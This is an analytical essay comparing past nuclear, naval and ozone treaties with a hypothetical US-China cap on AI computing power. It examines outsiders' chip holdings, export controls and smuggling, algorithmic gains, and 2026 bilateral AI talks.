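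- **Security.** Inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring country would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by building weapons of its own, than keep the agreement.

If satellites and spies provide enough transparency to deter cheating, the agreement needs no inspections. Otherwise, an agreement is possible only if the least access that deters cheating is no more than the most access that is safe for the inspected country. If inspections revealed nothing useful except violations, any amount of access would be safe, and the model implies that the two countries could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

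In Iraq in the 1990s, L was higher than H. To confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons programmes, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that guarded him. But the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors although it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

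The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can bring L and H closer together. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own weapons factories. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving it without revealing the design of the others. Moscow also decided that its generals were using secrecy partly to hide waste and incompetence.

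This theory helps explain why Washington and Moscow never limited stored and tactical warheads, and why China does not reveal which of its silos hold missiles. It explains less about Obama's offer, because New START's existing inspections could have checked a lower limit on deployed warheads.

Coe and Vaynman also argue that domestic opposition to arms control mostly comes from the same problem, because sceptics will not accept an agreement without intrusive monitoring. But American senators ruled out limits on missile defence in 2010 because they wanted the defences, and better inspections would not have changed their minds. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) asks why adversaries decide to negotiate at all, a question that comes before enforcement.

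### Which obstacles grow as numbers fall?

Missile defences, precision conventional weapons and British and French warheads all existed when Russia signed New START in 2010, so their existence alone cannot explain why Russia refused a lower limit three years later. They could still have contributed to the refusal if they mattered more at lower warhead numbers, or if Russia expected them to grow.

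Some obstacles become more serious as a limit falls, including other countries' warheads, hidden warheads and interceptors. If the limit fell from 1,550 to 1,033, a fixed number of any of these would be 1.5 times as large relative to the limit.

But the cut from the Moscow Treaty's upper limit of 2,200 warheads to New START's 1,550 had already made these obstacles 1.42 times as large relative to the limit, and Russia accepted that cut. The comparison is rough because the two treaties counted warheads differently, but the arithmetic doesn't make 1,550 a natural stopping point. The obstacles would become much more serious at a limit of 300 warheads, because Britain and France together would have almost twice that many.

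Other obstacles do not depend on the number of warheads. Distrust, linkage to disputes such as Ukraine, and the need for 67 votes in the Senate would make a treaty limit of 1,500 warheads almost as hard to conclude as a limit of 1,000. They can also prevent two countries from renewing a limit they already have.

This suggests a rough test. If two governments can agree to keep a limit but not to lower it, the main obstacle is probably something that gets worse at lower numbers, or one of them prefers its present forces. If they cannot even agree to keep the limit, something else is blocking them. Washington and Moscow extended New START in 2021, so their distrust after Crimea did not yet prevent an agreement. The test is imperfect because the extension did not need a Senate vote. In 2026 they did not agree to keep even the old limit.

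An outsider that is still building can also make an existing limit harder to keep. China's arsenal grew from about 16 percent of New START's warhead limit in 2013 to 40 percent in 2026. That growth was Washington's main reason for refusing to keep the limit in 2026. Russia's fear of American missile defences in 2013 was similar, since it was mostly about interceptors the United States had not yet built.

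### The naval treaties, 1922 to 1936

In Washington in February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the first treaty limiting navies. It covered battleships and battlecruisers, and set the total tonnage of the American, British and Japanese fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. The governments scrapped ships and stopped most battleship building.

Japan's admirals had wanted 70 percent of the American total instead of 60. According to a history of the treaties by the U.S. Naval Institute, an association for naval professionals, Japan accepted the lower figure in return for a freeze on fortifying Pacific islands and naval bases. An American fleet crossing the ocean would then have nowhere to resupply, so Japan could defend itself with fewer ships. Washington compensated Japan for a smaller fleet with a concession on bases, and Russia wanted a similar concession on missile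 defence in 2013.

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers and other smaller warships, and competition shifted to them. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to extend the limits to these ships. Britain insisted on having the most cruisers, Japan wanted a better ratio, and no head of government put much effort into a compromise.

A 1930 conference in London did limit these ships, by allowing Japan nearly 70 percent of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall but only about 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The United States also agreed not to finish its last heavy cruisers until 1938, which gave Japan a higher ratio until then. The Peace Economy Project, an American group critical of military spending, notes that some of the new limits were higher than what the countries already had. Those parts of the treaty were shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense.

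The compromise was very unpopular in the Japanese navy. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get the treaty approved, and an ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi soon afterwards. The admirals who had opposed the treaty then drove its supporters out of influential posts. After Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations, it demanded equality with Britain and the United States. In early 1934 Foreign Minister Koki Hirota told parliament that he doubted "whether it is rational to limit naval strength by ratios", according to a telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Japan walked out of another conference in London on 15 January 1936.

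Lack of verification did not cause the naval treaties to collapse. British and American officials thought that spies and newspapers could detect a new battleship long before it was finished, so Coe and Vaynman use the limits on capital ships as an example of an agreement that needed no inspections. A ship's size was harder to check. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent heavier than announced, and the historian Robert Kaufman found that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Downs and colleagues cite these violations as evidence that a deep treaty needs enforcement. They also include the battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it in 1937, after the limits had expired.

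After Japan left, its shipbuilding made it harder for the other powers to keep their remaining limits. Their new treaty had an "escalator clause", which let members exceed its limits if an outsider did. In another telegram from the Office of the Historian, American diplomats reported a British warning in 1937 that Japanese building could lead countries to invoke the clause and "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". The next year Britain, France and the United States asked Japan whether it was building 46,000-ton battleships, as Time reported. Japan refused to say, and they raised their own 35,000-ton limit.

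### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. It first required richer countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to end nearly all use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. The members also added more chemicals to the treaty, including some of the early replacements for CFCs.

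Downs and colleagues were sceptical of this success in 1996. They cited two studies suggesting that the protocol had mostly written down cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and noted that most of the fall in emissions came before countries ratified it. That may be true of the first cuts in rich countries, but is less convincing for later cuts in poorer countries, where demand for refrigerators was growing quickly.

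Several features of the protocol helped its members to keep tightening it:

- **Substitutes.** Chemical companies developed replacements for CFCs, which made each further cut cheaper. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.
- **Trade measures.** Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so an outsider could not easily profit by supplying them.
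- **Payments.** In 1990 the richer members agreed to set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.
- **Voting.** Members can speed up cuts in chemicals already covered without asking every national parliament to ratify a new treaty.

Scientists can also detect CFCs in the air, even from hidden factories. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned type, and in 2019 they traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions then fell. This monitoring reveals no military secrets, so it is much easier to accept than a visit to a warhead depot.

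The comparison with refrigerants is limited because a country that keeps using CFCs does not gain the power to disarm its neighbours. Substitutes for CFCs also made cuts easier for everyone, whereas American substitutes for some nuclear weapons (precision conventional missiles and missile defences) made Russia less willing to cut. China and Russia are too powerful for trade restrictions to force them into a nuclear treaty, but payments or limits on other weapons might persuade them.

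### Conditions that can stop further cuts

Downs and colleagues thought that changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined, though governments know little about how to produce such changes. Negotiators chose most of the remedies below.

| Condition | Worse at lower limits? | How to recognise it | What has relieved it elsewhere |
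|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders hold the same item | Yes | Their holdings are a growing share of the limit | Trade measures and payments in the Montreal Protocol |
| Defences could stop a smaller force | Yes | A country asks for limits on defences before it will cut | The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences |
| Cheating pays more | Yes | A small hidden stock would change the balance | Quicker detection and automatic penalties, as in trade |
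| Inspections reveal secrets | Often, because lower limits need closer checks | Governments agree on numbers but not on access | Satellites, and the factory sensor of 1987 |
| Competition moves to items without limits | Not necessarily | Spending shifts to those items | Limits on cruisers in 1930 and on CFC replacements |
| One side rejects its ratio | No | It demands equality, whatever the total | The freeze on Pacific bases in 1922 |
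| Distrust or linkage | No | Governments cannot agree even to keep an old limit | Separate talks, as during the Vietnam War |
| Domestic approval | No | Leaders sign, but legislators or the armed forces resist | Tightening by members' vote in the Montreal Protocol |

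## Would other countries' computing power limit a US-China cut in AI compute?

Other countries' warheads gave first Russia and then the United States a reason to refuse new limits. Chips in other countries could become a similar obstacle if the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power they use for AI and then tried to lower the limit. The two governments have no such agreement, so the evidence comes from draft treaties, estimates of who holds the chips, and American attempts since 2022 to keep the best chips out of China.

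### Two kinds of cap

"Compute" means computing power. Companies train AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and more calculations generally produce a more capable model. Analysts count the calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They count chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia.

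A compute cap can limit either the FLOP a developer may use to train one model (a cap on training runs) or the total number of chips a country may have (a cap on holdings). New START's warhead limit was a cap on holdings. The 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons worked more like a cap on training runs, because it restricted the size of each test but not the number of weapons.

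A holdings cap would affect many more companies than a cap on large training runs, which would directly affect only a few developers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the companies building the most advanced models, so cutting a country's total would affect many businesses that never train such a model.

### The draft agreements

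*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft treaty that proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The fullest proposal is from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task until developers can do it safely, which they think could take decades.

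| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so both would have broken the ban. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 operations a second, about half its rated speed, an unmonitored group of 16 would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a week and the upper threshold of 10^24 in roughly two years.

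Scher and colleagues describe a halt rather than a series of cuts, though they suggest reaching it in stages that begin with transparency measures. The United States and China would lead the agreement, sit on its executive council, and try to bring in every other country. Only members could own AI chips or chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Members would refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to non-members and could impose sanctions. If those failed, they could take other steps to disrupt a project.

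The proposal argues that two countries probably could not hold a limit alone, so it sets strict rules for non-members. It estimates that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-Chinese agreement without worldwide enforcement would fail in the same way, "likely in a couple of years". These estimates come from comparing different countries' models, and the proposal acknowledges that nobody knows how far today's best models are from superintelligence.

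### Who has the compute?

According to the most recent estimate by country, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of new AI compute between 2022 and mid-2026 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch relied mainly on customs records, which are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but many were weaker models.

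The American share of new compute is rising. It was 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that reproduced Epoch's figures.

All other countries share the remaining 18 percent. The table draws mainly on *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper. The Indian figure is from the Hindi news site ABP Live, and the Japanese entry combines Epoch AI's 2025 count of large clusters with a forecast discussed below.

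| Place | AI compute |
|---|---|
| Europe | All major publicly reported sites together appear smaller than one Amazon site in Indiana |
| India | About 1.6 percent of the world total |
| Japan | Marginal in 2025, with large sites planned |
| South Korea, Australia, Italy | No major publicly known site in operation in June 2026 |
| Gulf states | Offer energy and capital to developers; major projects in the United Arab Emirates move about as fast as American ones |

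Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins looked at which countries host the chips that public cloud companies rent out. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises their categories. A few countries form a "Compute North" with enough chips to develop AI. Countries in the "Compute South" have chips that mostly run models developed elsewhere, and those in the "Compute Desert" have no meaningful AI compute.

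Other countries may gain a somewhat larger share of AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures compute by the electricity the chips use, assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and other countries outside the United States 11 percent, leaving the United States with about 69 percent. The largest planned projects outside the United States, Europe and China add up to almost 24 gigawatts, more than the 21 expected for all of Europe. But developers may never finish some of them, and the war in Iran could disrupt Gulf investment.

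### Two parties with 100 units and an outsider with 10

Suppose two countries have 100 units of compute each and an outsider has 10. If the two cut to 30 units each, each still has three times as much as the outsider, about the same margin Russia would have had over France with 1,000 deployed warheads. If they cut to 10 each, they no longer have a lead over the outsider.

Losing its warhead lead over France would not by itself endanger Russia, because Russia could still retaliate with an arsenal the size of France's. With compute, each party may care most about its lead, since a rival with more compute can usually train a better model. An outsider's compute can also grow much faster than France's arsenal ever did. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. The next table assumes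 that the outsider's compute grows at that rate while the parties stay at their limit.

| Limit on each party | Lead over the outsider | Time until the outsider catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 to 1 | 23 months |
| 30 | 3 to 1 | 11 months |
| 10 | None | None |

Growth may now be slower. The compute in newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, a three-to-one lead would last about 14 months. To keep a cut to 30 for years, the parties would also have to stop the outsider from buying more chips.

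The real shares are very different from those in the example because the two parties are not equal. The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, China 10% and India 1.6%.

| Agreement | United States | China | All other countries | China's lead over India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 10 | 18 | 6 to 1 |
| Both cut by 70 percent | 22 | 3 | 18 | 2 to 1 |
| Equal limit of 10 | 10 | 10 | 18 | 6 to 1 |
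| Equal limit of 3 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 2 to 1 |

The United States could cut to 54 units of compute and still have three times as much as all other countries except China combined. China already has less than those countries combined, so their compute would limit Chinese cuts long before American ones. An equal limit of 10 units would avoid that problem because China would not have to cut, but the United States would have to give up 86 percent of its compute. The two governments would probably argue first about the ratio between them, as Japan and the United States did over battleships, and later about India or Europe.

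### Why a low limit on training runs needs more members

Countries' shares of computing power matter much less if the cap applies to training runs, because an outsider needs only enough chips for one run above the limit. The figures below assume 10^15 operations a second per H100 and no losses from linking many chips together, so a real run would need somewhat more chips.

| Cap on a training run | H100s needed to exceed it in 30 days |
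|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | About 390,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 39,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 3,900 |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 390 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. India's 1.6 percent share would be about 270,000, too few to exceed 10^27 FLOP in a month but far more than it would need to exceed the lower caps. A country with a hundredth of India's chips could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than five days. Each time the limit is cut tenfold, an outsider needs a tenth as many chips to exceed it, so more countries, companies and universities could do so.

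Two countries could therefore agree on their own to a high cap on runs, but they could not safely lower it very far unless other countries joined. Nuclear treaties have no close equivalent to this problem, because a third country that builds a few hundred warheads does not cancel the effect of limits on thousands.

### Whose total does a foreign data centre count in?

Unlike a warhead, which belongs to the country that can fire it, a chip may be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a customer in a third. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of that compute is outside the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, do not own most of the chips they use. *Trends in AI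 Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) also cautions that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can rent many clusters remotely.

Chinese companies rent American chips in Japan and elsewhere in Asia, which American export rules generally allow, according to Antena 3's *Taiwanul a descoperit că se face contrabandă cu cipurile Nvidia*. A treaty would have to assign those chips to Japan, to the American or Japanese owner, or to China. Each rule leaves a different gap:

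- **By location.** An American company could move 5 of its country's 30 units to the Gulf and the United States could then build 5 more at home. The outsider's total would appear to rise from 10 to 15, although Americans would still own the extra units.
- **By owner.** Moving chips abroad would no longer help, but a Chinese company could rent as many as it liked from foreign owners.
- **By user.** The count would match what each country can train, but customers change from week to week, so inspectors would need records from every cloud company.

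Britain's leased Trident missiles raised a similar question, which the United States and Russia settled by leaving them out. They could do so because Britain had few missiles and took decades to replace them, but owners can rent out AI chips within minutes. Counting chips by owner looks the most practical for a limit on holdings, since Epoch can already estimate ownership from public data, although many chips fall into its "Other" group. A limit on training runs would have to apply to whoever uses the chips.

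Data centres in other countries may also be easier to control than they appear from national figures. Research summarised in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* found that control depends on ownership and supply chains as well as location. Washington could order an American company to observe a limit in its data centres in Japan or India. The host government could object or seize the site, but it would then lose the company's engineers and future chips.

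### Chip supply as pressure on outsiders

The United States and Russia could not stop France from building warheads, but they would have had much more influence if France had needed to buy them all from a handful of foreign companies. Countries get AI chips in roughly that way. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical inputs: advanced wafers, TSMC's packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Most of that memory comes from South Korean companies.

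China's experience shows how hard it is to replace these suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. India, France or a Gulf state would start further behind than China.

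American export controls also show the limits of this pressure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's compute. Epoch drew partly on interviews, contracts, photographs and other reports of chips for sale inside China. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

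Taiwan opened its first investigation into the diversion of AI chips only in May 2026, after years of American pressure. Prosecutors suspect that three people sent at least one shipment to China through Japan and Hong Kong. Neither Taiwan nor Singapore has its own export controls on such chips, so prosecutors rely on other laws.

Export controls have probably kept China's share of compute well below what its economy could have bought. They would work at least as well at stopping a smaller outside country from growing to 30 units, but they would be a poor way to enforce a very low limit on training runs. Within a month, a single buyer who gathered the 660,000 smuggled chips could exceed every cap in the table above, and one with 390 could exceed the lowest.

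China's participation would make an agreement easier to enforce. Without it, a country that cannot buy from Nvidia can try to buy from Huawei. If the US and China both restricted sales, other countries would have no large supplier left. But the chip factories and chip-making machines are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments would not be part of a two-country agreement and would have to give up sales to enforce it.

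### Chips already sold and models already public

Stopping chip sales to other countries would leave them with the chips they already own, though these would soon matter less if the world's computing power kept growing. If sales to every country except the United States and China stopped today, and the world total still grew to 3.3 times its current size in a year, the other countries' share would fall from 18 percent to between 5 and 6 percent. Under a cap, the American and Chinese totals would stay level or fall, so the other countries' share would not shrink until their chips wore out.

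Scher and colleagues therefore propose finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones. Intelligence agencies would combine sales records, electricity-use data, inspections and whistleblower reports. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total.

Open-weight models create a further problem. Their developers publish the trained numbers, or weights, that make the models work, so anyone with suitable chips can download and adapt them. A non-member could keep using and improving models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B after the proposed agreement had banned training runs of their size, and no government could recall the copies. This problem doesn't arise with warheads because a country can't get them by copying another country's.

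The weights also weaken a cut among the members. Lowering the limit from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would restrict new training runs, but the members would keep every model they had trained under the old limit. The cut would slow improvement without reducing what each country could already do. An outsider could catch up with the last public models and then move past them.

### Could a two-country deal bring in the rest?

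Scher and colleagues think that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other countries, because the two have great political influence and lead in AI. They could offer other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on those that refused to join. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree, and expect other countries to join once they understand the risks better.

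The distribution of compute gives this view some support. The United States and China together have more than four-fifths of the total, and most other countries depend on American companies for chips. The Montreal Protocol also grew from a smaller group, partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

But Scher and colleagues' own nuclear example is discouraging. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues consider it unacceptable for even one country to build superintelligence, so their agreement would have to work better than one of the world's most widely accepted treaties.

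Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy do not discuss a cap, but their argument gives reasons to doubt that other countries would adopt one too. They see data centres as a source of national power and want democracies to pool their energy, money and factories to build more. They also found that speed matters most to investors. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life and drop the United States from first to fifth in their ranking, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A limit that applied only in the United States would work like a long delay and give investors a reason to build in those four countries instead.

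Washington would control some of that movement, because American companies would own many of the new sites and a treaty could count them by owner. Governments that want their own chips, as several in Europe and the Gulf do, are harder cases. The two parties could begin a cap on holdings alone and use chip sales to bring these governments in over several years, while their own lead was still large. They could not begin alone with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a university with a few hundred chips could exceed it. In either case, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would need to join early, because the two parties could not control the supply of new chips without them.

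## Would uncounted technology and outside disputes block deeper compute caps?

Russia refused a lower warhead limit partly because of interceptors and conventional missiles, which New START did not limit. A compute cap would have gaps too. Even if every country with advanced chips joined, developers could build more capable models without exceeding the cap by finding better algorithms, using more computing power to run their models, or spreading a training run over many small sites. The United States and China would also bring their other disputes to the talks, above all those over chips and Taiwan.

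### Better algorithms

As developers improve their algorithms, the methods they use to design and train models, they need fewer calculations to train a model of the same ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level was falling about threefold a year. Others put the yearly gain near sixfold, and Aaron Scher of MIRI has since suggested 16-fold to 60-fold. Part of the difference is that Scher measured how quickly later models catch up with a capability that a leading model already has. Catching up is easier than getting there first, because followers can copy published methods or train on the leading model's answers.

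Suppose that a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and a treaty limits every run to 10^25, a tenth as much. The time until a permitted run can reach that capability is:

years = log(10) ÷ log(yearly gain)

| Yearly gain | Wait with a tenth of the compute | Wait with a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.5 years |
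| 60 times | 7 months | 1.7 years |

MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is a thousandth of a 10^27 FLOP run. To keep the capability out of reach for longer than the table shows, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit. At a threefold yearly gain, they would need to divide it by three every year, so a limit of 10^26 would fall below 10^24 in a little over four years.

These rates come from a period when companies were buying chips quickly and researchers could test many ideas on them. A cap on chip holdings would leave fewer chips for experiments and might slow the gains. A cap on training runs would slow them much less, because researchers can test most ideas in runs far below the limit. Inspectors would find it much harder to check compliance with MIRI's proposed ban on research towards superintelligence than to count chips.

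### A reason to cut again, or to refuse?

If both governments mainly feared what an advanced model might do, better algorithms would give them reason to lower the cap repeatedly. Better algorithms would also make each cut easier to accept. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer whose limit fell by two-thirds could still train a model next year as good as this year's. Substitutes for CFCs made cuts easier for members of the Montreal Protocol in much the same way.

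If the governments mainly feared each other, the gains from better methods could lead them to refuse deeper caps. Suppose both sides accept a limit of 10 units of compute, but one side's methods need only half as much for the same result. Its 10 units are then equivalent to 20 of its rival's. After a cut to 3 units each, its 3 would be equivalent to 6, so it would still have a two-to-one advantage. Interceptors matter more as forces shrink, but better methods give the same proportional advantage at any level of compute, so the side with worse methods would have the same objection to any equal limit.

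China would also struggle to learn how far behind it was. In September 2026 Trump said the United States led China by at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If a one-year lead came entirely from better methods, it would be worth three times the compute at the lowest estimate, and China could ask for a limit three times the American one. If the lead came from having more chips, an equal limit would remove it. Inspectors could determine the source of the lead only by studying how each company trains its models, which is among the companies' most valuable secrets. As in the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, the inspections that reassured one side would also give it the other's advantage.

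### Computing power for running models

A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on a problem, or by running many copies and keeping the best answer. A cap on training runs would not limit this. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the largest permitted run would occupy about 3,900 H100s for a month. A company with 100,000 H100s could use the other 96,100 to run models.

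It could also use them to prepare for the next training run. Models can write practice problems and worked answers for their successors. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, developers adjust a model based on the results of its attempts at tasks, and much of the computing goes into producing those attempts. Negotiators would have to decide how much of this computing counts towards the limit. New START's negotiators faced a similar choice over bombers and settled on an arbitrary number.

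A cap on chip holdings would close this gap because the same chips train and run models, but far more businesses would lobby against it.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer could also divide a run among small groups of chips and link them over the internet. Each group would train separately for a while and then share its results with the others. The links are much slower than the cables inside a data centre, so the developer would waste some computing power.

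MIRI's proposal allows unmonitored groups of 16 H100s. At perfect efficiency, 25 of these groups could exceed its limit of 10^24 FLOP within a month, at a cost of about $12.5 million in 2025 prices. Exceeding a limit of 10^26 FLOP in a month would take more than 2,400 groups and about $1.2 billion. Lower compute limits are therefore much easier to evade, just as lower warhead limits were easier to evade with hidden warheads.

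### What the United States and China have discussed

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to hold the first official US-Chinese talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks and international governance, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the two governments planned to resume the talks. Asia Times (2026) wrote that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries.

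Trade officials prepared the new agreement. US Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September for economic talks, and their delegations also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

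The White House called the US-China channel the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for the much-smarter-than-human systems that MIRI wants to prevent. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

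China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) listed the dialogue alongside tariff cuts, Iran's nuclear programme and two pandas for a zoo in Atlanta. The list included a promise of a further exchange on AI in November, but nothing on chip exports or Taiwan.

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention limits on computing power. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, but reports of the summit describe no separate session between officials.

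### Military AI

The most specific result from Shenzhen concerned weapons. The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the two governments left the agreement out of all their written statements after the talks. In Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

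The word "major" is open to interpretation. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure might rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

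Before the summit, the *South China Morning Post* reported that American, Chinese and Russian officials had also explored an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, according to Khaama Press (2026). In their joint declaration, the three leaders promised only a general dialogue on nuclear risks.

Such rules would be easier to agree on than a compute cap, because neither country would have to give up chips or models. But they would be hard to verify, since an outsider cannot see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved one.

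### Which disputes have they linked?

Bessent wanted to keep the military understanding separate from the AI race, saying it had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American companies must stay ahead because attackers were using dangerous Chinese models in cyberattacks, and he saw a lead as the best defence. The new alert channel might help in a cyber crisis, but his argument makes cyber operations a reason to build more powerful models rather than limit them.

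| Dispute | How the two governments treated it in the AI talks |
|---|---|
| Trade | Linked in practice. The same officials ran both sets of talks |
| Chip exports | Kept apart. Washington tightened its controls days before Shenzhen |
| Military AI | Discussed by the leaders, but kept apart from the AI race |
| Cyber operations | Possibly covered by the incident channel. No agreed limits |
| Taiwan | Raised by Xi at the same meeting as AI, with no stated link |

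The chip controls were the hardest test. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers could rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This partly closed the gap that rented chips would leave in a cap. Xi met Trump anyway and discussed AI with him. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* described Trump as holding off on tougher chip restrictions to avoid worsening relations, but the Commerce Department's action shows that he had not held off on all of them.

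The trade link could matter sooner, because the two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, Bessent and He will have less reason to meet, and the AI talks may lose the officials who have been leading them.

Xi gave Taiwan more weight than any AI question. He told Trump that Washington must "do the right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks in relations, The Korea Times reported. China refused further nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to the island, so it could refuse AI talks for the same reason.

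### Who wants to slow down?

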